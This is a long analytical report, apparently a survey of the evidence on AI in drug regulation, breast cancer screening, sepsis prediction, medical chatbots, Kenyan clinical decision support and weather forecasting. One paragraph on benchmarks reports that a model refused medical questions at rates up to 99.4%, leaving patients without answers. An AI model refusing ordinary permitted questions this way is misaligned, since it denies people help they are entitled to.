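A second draft, issued on 27 October, would let a company get approval for a family of gene edits with one application. If two children have different mutations in the same gene, the company could keep the same editor and change the guide RNA. Beam Therapeutics, which develops base editors, expects each new version to need about 10% of the work of a full application, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026). The public comment period closed on 27 November, so a final version probably won't be issued soon.

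Reusing a technology can also spread its faults. In June 2025, the FDA let Sarepta Therapeutics reuse data about a virus that carries its gene therapies into cells. The agency withdrew this permission weeks later, citing three deaths linked to the technology, as BioSpace's *Busy FDA Gives Rare Disease Sector Complementary Pathways* reports.

For drugs in general, the FDA has focused on asking for fewer trials and reviewing them faster. In February 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, moved away from the long-standing requirement for two major trials, according to HealthDay's *New FDA Proposal Aims to Help Patients With Hard-to-Treat Diseases* (2026). Companies often run both trials at the same time, as Takeda did with zasocitinib, so the change may save more money than time.

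The FDA also approved a lung cancer drug, Hernexeos, 44 days after the company applied, under a voucher scheme for fast reviews (MyChesCo's *FDA Unveils Ultra-Rare Therapy Path, Fast-Tracks Lung Drug*). OpenAI puts the usual review at 9.9 months, down from 26.6 months in 1992. Cutting every review to 44 days would save about eight months out of a total of eight to ten years.

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a risk-based approach to evidence from AI. A company would state what question its AI model answers and how much a decision depends on the answer. The more harm a wrong answer could do, the more evidence the company would need that the model is reliable. The proposal doesn't cover AI used only to discover drugs. In June 2026, FDA officials said they were receiving more applications that combine AI with data from ordinary medical care, according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry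 meeting. But a month later, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

That turnover has continued. Makary resigned in May, and in July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from policies Makary had announced in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner took over as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The agency also had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If AI sends many more drugs into trials, the FDA will need people to review them.

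## AI in breast cancer screening

Software that reads medical scans can go on sale without the years of human trials that a drug needs. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly in breast cancer screening. In January 2020, Google researchers reported that an AI system read stored breast X-rays (mammograms) more accurately than radiologists. Six years later, the final results of a Swedish trial of another company's software showed that radiologists using AI found a larger share of cancers while doing far less reading. Nobody knows yet whether using AI in screening prevents deaths.

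### What old scans can show

Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram every one to three years. In most of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram and call the woman back for more tests if they suspect cancer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers they catch, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear.

Scott McKinney and colleagues, in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), ran Google's system on British and American mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they knew, and compared its answers with the original radiologists' decisions. The AI's false-positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 1.2 percentage points in the British data and 5.7 points in the American data. Its rate of missed cancers was also lower, by 2.7 and 9.4 points respectively.

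In a separate test, the AI outperformed all six radiologists who read a set of scans. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a random woman with cancer than to a random woman without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AI's AUC was 11.5 percentage points above the radiologists' average.

Comparisons like this can overstate how well AI performs relative to radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies in which AI did better than radiologists who were reading scans for an experiment, but only about as well as radiologists had done in real screening. Radiologists may read less carefully, or differently, when no patient depends on the answer.

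Researchers testing AI on old scans also can't do a biopsy when it flags a woman whom radiologists cleared years ago, so they have to check whether doctors diagnosed a cancer later. And the radiologists who read those scans never saw the AI's answer. McKinney and colleagues simulated using the AI as a second reader and found that it could cut the human second reader's work by 88% without losing accuracy, but a simulation can't show whether radiologists would trust the AI too much or ignore it.

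Computer-aided detection, an earlier technology that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, did well in experiments. In practice, it led to more recalls, more biopsies and slower reading without finding more cancers, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*.

### How the Swedish trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

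The trial used Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

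About 90% of scans were each read by one radiologist, and the rest by two. Every 100 scans therefore took about 110 readings, instead of the 200 needed if two radiologists read every scan. That is a cut of about 45%, close to the 44% the researchers measured.

They reported that figure in 2023, in an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The result was enough to show that dropping most second readings had not caused radiologists to find fewer cancers.

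### The final results

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines their results with the case counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

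| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer's report that AI "reduces" these cancers by 12% is therefore too strong.

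The trial did meet its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers had set the margin at 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%. That result is useful even if AI prevents no interval cancers, because the new method almost halves the amount of reading.

The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of an aggressive type (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but they are small enough that they could be due to chance.

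The results may not fully apply in other settings, because all four sites were in Sweden and used the same AI system and type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

### Why interval cancers are the better endpoint

Finding more cancers helps a woman only if earlier treatment changes her outcome. The number of interval cancers is a closer measure of that benefit, because screening failed to catch these cancers in time and they tend to be more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of them on the previous mammogram.

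Sensitivity sounds like a measure of missed cancers too, but it can rise without any fall in their number. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Suppose AI had found its 76 extra cancers but the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93:

338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%

So about two thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% would have appeared even if AI had not prevented a single interval cancer.

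Confirming a 12% reduction would take a far larger trial than MASAI, which recorded 175 interval cancers. Researchers would need about 2,600 to have a 90% chance of detecting the reduction, according to the event formula used earlier for drug trials. At MASAI's rate, that would require almost 1.6 million women.

Interval cancers are a surrogate endpoint for deaths. Doctors can cure many of them, and some women would die even if a radiologist had found their cancer a year sooner. Measuring deaths takes longer. The Swedish Two-County trial, which compared mammography with no screening in more than 130,000 women, began in 1977 and first reported fewer deaths in 1985. AI adds a smaller improvement to existing screening, so its effect on deaths would be harder to detect.

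### Overdiagnosis

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. It does harm because doctors usually can't tell which cancers are harmless, so they offer surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for nearly all of them. In 2012, an independent panel led by Michael Marmot estimated that British screening prevented about 1,300 deaths a year and overdiagnosed about 4,000 women.

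In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers than those without it, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so included some that the next screening would have caught and some that would never have caused trouble. The trial's results so far don't show how many there were of each. If most were early finds, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round, though the drop will be smaller if many were overdiagnosed.

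*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to be dangerous than in-situ cancers, which haven't spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began. But small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. An earlier MASAI analysis also found 68 in-situ cancers with AI and 45 without, an increase of about half, compared with about a quarter for invasive cancers. The panel may be right, but results from the next screening round will test its view better than tumour size does.

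### Permission to sell comes early

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical software as a device. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, tests on stored images are often enough. A device with no such equivalent needs a fuller review, and the riskiest devices need evidence closer to what the FDA requires for drugs.

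The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and about three quarters of them are for radiology. John Lin and colleagues reviewed the agency's summaries for 691 devices on the list. Fewer than 2% of the summaries reported a randomised trial, and fewer than 1% reported what happened to patients. Some companies may have had evidence that the summaries left out, but a hospital choosing a product would have struggled to find it.

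In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark. For most diagnostic software, the company hires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to check its clinical evidence and the way it manages quality. The evidence doesn't have to come from a randomised trial.

Transpara is authorised in both places. Unlike a drug, it went on sale before its most important test, the MASAI trial. The FDA first cleared it in 2018, more than two years before MASAI enrolled its first woman and seven years before the final results.

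Software also changes faster than researchers can run trials. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. In a test on Norwegian scans, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The update probably makes it safer to have only one reader check low-scoring scans, but no randomised trial has tested the new version.

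### A sepsis model that missed most cases

AI can also be less accurate in a new hospital than in its developer's tests. The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which each hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death. Epic, which makes electronic record systems for hospitals, added a model that calculates each patient's risk and alerts staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, though the FDA had not reviewed it.

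Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis and missed the other two thirds. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

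*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests, so in one of them the model did worse than guessing. A likely reason for this wide variation is that the first version weighed each piece of data the same way everywhere, although hospitals differ in their patients, how often they run blood tests and how they record the results.

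Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the new version is better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 hospital stays. But accuracy still varied between institutions, and staff received many false alarms.

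Breast screening software has a milder version of the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a newer Google system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On 115,973 past mammograms, the system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are lower than MASAI's, partly because the researchers counted cancers found up to 39 months later. They then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. Its scores were distributed differently from those on the old scans, so the researchers had to reset the threshold for calling a scan suspicious.

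### Payment, software and liability

Computer-aided detection also shows how much payment affects adoption. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002. By 2012, radiologists were using it for more than 80% of screening mammograms, though a large study by Constance Lehman and colleagues later found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. Medicare has since stopped paying for it separately. Insurers often don't pay for the newer AI either, and some US clinics have charged women $40 or more for it.

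European programmes have a clearer financial reason than US ones to use AI, because it can replace a second reading they already pay for. But they save that money only if their rules allow a single reader. Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read every mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so MASAI's 44% saving in reading workload doesn't apply there.

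Hospitals also have to connect the software to their image archive and to the system that assigns scans to radiologists. Under MASAI's rule, the score has to arrive before anyone reads the scan, because it determines how many people read it. Staff need a fallback for scans the AI can't process, such as those of some women with breast implants, and somebody has to check whether the scores change after a new machine is installed or software is updated.

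If a cancer goes unnoticed, a court may have to decide whether the radiologist, the hospital or the software company is responsible. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 73% of mock jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who overrules an AI flag is usually right, but the rare mistake may now be harder to defend. For software companies, a new EU law will treat software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 as a product for liability purposes.

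### Screening programmes in late 2026

Some programmes adopted AI before MASAI's final results. Swedish regions organise their own screening, and some use AI routinely. Radiologists in the Copenhagen area have used it since 2021. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Danish radiologists found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 7.0 without, and that false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

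Neither study was randomised. The Danish researchers compared periods before and after the change, and German radiologists could choose when to use the AI. Still, the gains are similar to MASAI's, so MASAI's result is less likely to be a fluke. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, adds a study in South Korea's national programme in which single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI. It warns against averaging the trials, because they used AI in different ways.

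Other countries are still deciding whether to use AI in screening. Ireland's health service is "exploring" it because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

Britain has begun the largest trial so far, called EDITH. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for China's Xinhua news agency, that it started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will expand to 30 sites and almost 700,000 women. One of its leaders is Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist who also worked on Google's 2020 study. The government announced the trial in February 2025 and planned to start it that April, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, so it began 19 months late.

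ISRCTN's trial registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. In one, two people read each scan as usual. In another, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI determines whether one or two people read each scan, much as in MASAI. Each site uses one of several AI products, so the results should apply more widely than MASAI's.

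EDITH's first analysis will cover only cancers found and women recalled. The researchers will count interval cancers after at least three more years of follow-up. Recruitment is due to take about three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), so the interval cancer results probably won't arrive before 2032, 12 years after Google's study.

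EDITH may be too small to settle whether AI prevents interval cancers. Each comparison will involve about 440,000 women, and confirming a 12% reduction would require 2,600 interval cancers. Published rates run from 0.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 women, and even the highest would produce only about 2,200 cases.

The NHS says it will change its screening only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

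## Medical chatbots: exam scores and results with patients

Language models scored above the pass mark on medical licensing questions in December 2022. People can ask chatbots about symptoms such as chest pain without a doctor checking the answers. By June 2026, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). That month, researchers published one of the first randomised trials of whether such a model improves patients' health. Clinicians who used it wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial found no clear effect on how often treatment failed.

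### From exam questions to graded conversations

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient's age, symptoms and test results and offers several diagnoses or treatments. The pass mark is about 60%. A Google model scored 67.6% in December 2022, and a successor scored 86.5% five months later.

By 2026, both medical knowledge and refusals to answer affected scores. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 equalled or beat every other model tested on MedQA, but only on the questions it answered. With refusals included, it appeared to do worse than its predecessors. Its refusal rate ranged from 8.0% to 99.4% across the study's benchmarks. The paper attributes the lower scores to refusals rather than lack of competence, but a patient whose question is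 refused still has no answer.

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models in conditions closer to real use (HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025)). It contains 5,000 invented but realistic conversations, and 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write the marking criteria. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and another language model checks which criteria the reply meets.

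Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The doctors might give 10 points for advising urgent care if the baby is under three months old and 5 for asking about feeding, and take away 8 for suggesting aspirin. A reply that gives the urgent-care advice, suggests aspirin and doesn't ask about feeding would score (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%.

OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o (2024) and 59.8% for o3 (2025). A harder version, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' work. The first three scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the last three come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026.

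| Who or what wrote the answers | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1% |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, using GPT-5.4 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, at launch | 63.4% |

About a third of the test comes from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and hard conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A short, correct answer can also miss points for leaving out details. The doctors' score of 43.7% therefore doesn't mean they give bad advice more than half the time.

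In a separate comparison in June 2026, doctors rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above answers written by other doctors. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, as it did most of the tests in the table.

MedQA supplies all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. HealthBench can reward a model for asking about a missing symptom, but the conversation ends there. Neither test measures whether a real person would mention the symptom, understand the reply or act on it.

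### When people use the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. For each one, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

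The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
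| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models did much worse than the models alone. No group using the models named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of cases or chose the right level of care in more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using models named one, about 47% of the control group did.

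Information was lost at two points. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants, partly because people left things out. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later.

The second drop, from 69% to about a third, came when participants decided what to take from the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. In participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better, so participants weren't good at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones. One explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

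The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 95% to a third probably overstates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 on average. Choosing the right level of care matters more for a patient's safety, and the models alone did that only 56% of the time. Participants were also imagining an illness from a page of text, and someone who is really ill may describe it better or, if frightened, worse.

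The study's most useful finding for developers is that tests without human participants didn't predict these results. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. In another test, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

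### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now well out of date. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for missing context and less likely to overlook warning signs. A model that asks the right questions depends less on what a person thinks to mention, so these improvements address the first loss directly. They may help less with the second loss, because people still have to decide which suggestions to believe.

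OpenAI's evidence comes from doctors reading replies, though, and Bean and colleagues showed that good replies can be a poor guide to what people do. There are newer randomised trials of chatbots, including one in 2026 on helping patients move from primary to specialist care, but preparing for an appointment is a different task from deciding whether to call an ambulance. Repeating the Oxford-led study with a 2026 model would be fairly cheap, since its participants were paid £2.25 each and the scenarios already exist.

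In the study, people who used the models chose the right level of care about as often as people who searched the web. For those models, this suggests a milder conclusion than that of Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care (UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

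### A second check in Nairobi's clinics

A model may be more useful to a clinician, who knows which symptoms matter and can recognise a bad suggestion. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' work.

AI Consult runs in the background each time a clinician finishes a key part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

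*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and helped with the analysis.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
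|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

By these figures, treatment errors were common with or without the tool. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits lowers the rate by 7.2 percentage points. If that is a 12.7% reduction, clinicians made these errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about half of visits with it.

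The size of the effect is uncertain because the doctors on the panel saw only the records. AI Consult led clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 without it. The panel couldn't distinguish a clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer from one who never asked. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, especially for history-taking, where the effect was largest. The panel doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

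When called eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered the call. Patients' reports can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had wanted a prescription.

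### Getting clinicians to use it

Penda's first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, ran only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically.

During the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits. The rate was about the same among clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance.

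Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts arrived too slowly, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. They also changed the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't offer. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when an alert could no longer help, so Penda coached them to type during the visit. Respected colleagues in each clinic promoted the tool, and each clinician could see how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'.

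The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning from the alerts. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this second period, so it reflects the combined effect of the coaching and the software.

Early in the rollout, a baby died after being seen for vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen by a clinician who had AI Consult. The tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts weren't yet appearing reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

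### The randomised trial with patient outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed almost immediately. It randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

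Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics than others, the raw totals mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. The adjusted estimate is better, but it is still compatible with no benefit.

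Care again looked better in the written records with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to about the same share of feverish patients (76% with the tool, 79% without), and the trial found no improvement in how they diagnosed or treated high blood pressure or child malnutrition. This supports the suspicion that the tool improves records more than decisions, although the numbers for some of these conditions were small.

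Another explanation is that most patients at these clinics get better whatever the clinician does. Only 2% of treatments failed, so even a good tool could prevent few failures. Confirming a 23% reduction would take about 615 failures by the event formula used earlier for drug trials, but this trial recorded 196. Reaching 615 would take roughly 29,000 patients, and more in practice because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. For rarer outcomes such as hospital admission and death, the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

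The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and partly followed it in 57%. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the European Union and Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A general chatbot can therefore answer medical questions without the authorisation that breast screening software needs. OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026 and says it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company that sold the same model as a tool for diagnosing patients would normally need authorisation.

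Some rules apply to chatbots whatever their purpose. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. EU law requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Neither requires companies to show that their chatbots' health advice helps anyone.

A 2016 US law exempts some software for clinicians from medical device rules. The software must work from medical information such as notes rather than from scans, and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026, for example by allowing more tools that recommend a single option. A tool like AI Consult might qualify, since it gives a reason with every alert.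 But a language model's stated reason isn't always what produced its answer, so it is debatable whether a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations.

The EU has stricter rules, under which a notified body must usually check software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, whether the user is a doctor or a patient. In Kenya, Penda's first study had approval from the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and a research ethics committee. Those approvals covered the research and didn't certify that the tool improves health.

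Under US rules, software that openly offers patients a diagnosis faces stricter requirements than a similar tool for doctors. A general chatbot faces almost none, even though millions of people use it for the same purpose.

### Access first or trials first?

The public can use a new chatbot the day it is released, whereas a new drug must go through trials first. OpenAI can measure some things after release, and it reported in June 2026 that the share of health replies with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. But it can't tell from a conversation whether someone went to hospital in time. If bad advice led even one in 100,000 users to delay urgent care, that would affect 2,300 people a week, and an equally rare benefit would help as many.

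The case for early access is strongest where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A Nairobi clinician often has no senior colleague to ask, so without AI Consult there would often be no second opinion. Excluding the cost of building the tool and coaching staff, the model costs about $0.04 per patient, less than the trial's estimated saving of $0.15 on antibiotics. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard an unusual heart sound in a baby and credits AI Consult with helping her refer the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

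OpenAI argues that the main obstacle is now the gap between what models can do and how health systems use them. Penda's experience supports this, because the same model had little effect until the clinics changed how people worked with it.

Supporters of running trials before adoption can point to the same clinics. Before it used language models, Penda built simple decision trees into its records system and ran other quality programmes. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90%. Spending money and staff time on an unproven tool can leave less for measures like these. Adoption also makes later trials harder. After the first study, Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that they "probably wouldn't want" their clinicians to be completely without the tool. Managers who feel this way will be reluctant to have some clinicians work without it as a control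 group.

The evidence supports early access more strongly for clinicians' tools than for public chatbots. Two randomised comparisons of AI Consult found no sign of serious harm, and a clinician makes each decision. The best trial so far with members of the public found chatbots no better than a web search, which is available almost everywhere chatbots are.

Health systems can introduce a tool and test it at the same time. Penda first gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and compared them with the rest. A chatbot company could likewise release a new version to a random half of its users, but it would need their consent to find out what happened to their health.

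## AI weather forecasts

AI weather models went from leading on benchmarks to routine use in just over two years. In late 2022, they began to outscore the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which meteorologists generally regard as the world's best. ECMWF put its own AI model into daily operation on 25 February 2025. Medical chatbots spread even faster, but ECMWF had run its model on live weather for 16 months before relying on it. There is much less evidence on whether AI forecasts have saved lives or money.

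### Solving equations on a supercomputer

Every ECMWF forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, called an analysis. To make it, ECMWF combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast, which fills in where observations are missing. This step is called data assimilation.

ECMWF's physics-based model then uses the equations of fluid flow and heat to calculate how the air will move, warm and cool. Its grid points are about 9 km apart, so it can only approximate smaller features such as individual clouds. A 15-day forecast takes about 52 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each, according to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023).

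Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. If ten of the 50 show a storm reaching a city, the chance of that happening is roughly 20%.

### How GraphCast and GenCast learn

Google DeepMind's GraphCast contains no equations of physics. It learned from ERA5, an archive of reconstructed past weather that ECMWF made by feeding old observations through the 2016 version of its physics model. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained it on the years 1979 to 2017 as follows:

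1. GraphCast receives the global weather at one moment and six hours earlier. Each snapshot has 227 measurements at about a million grid points, or 236 million numbers.
2. It predicts the weather six hours later.
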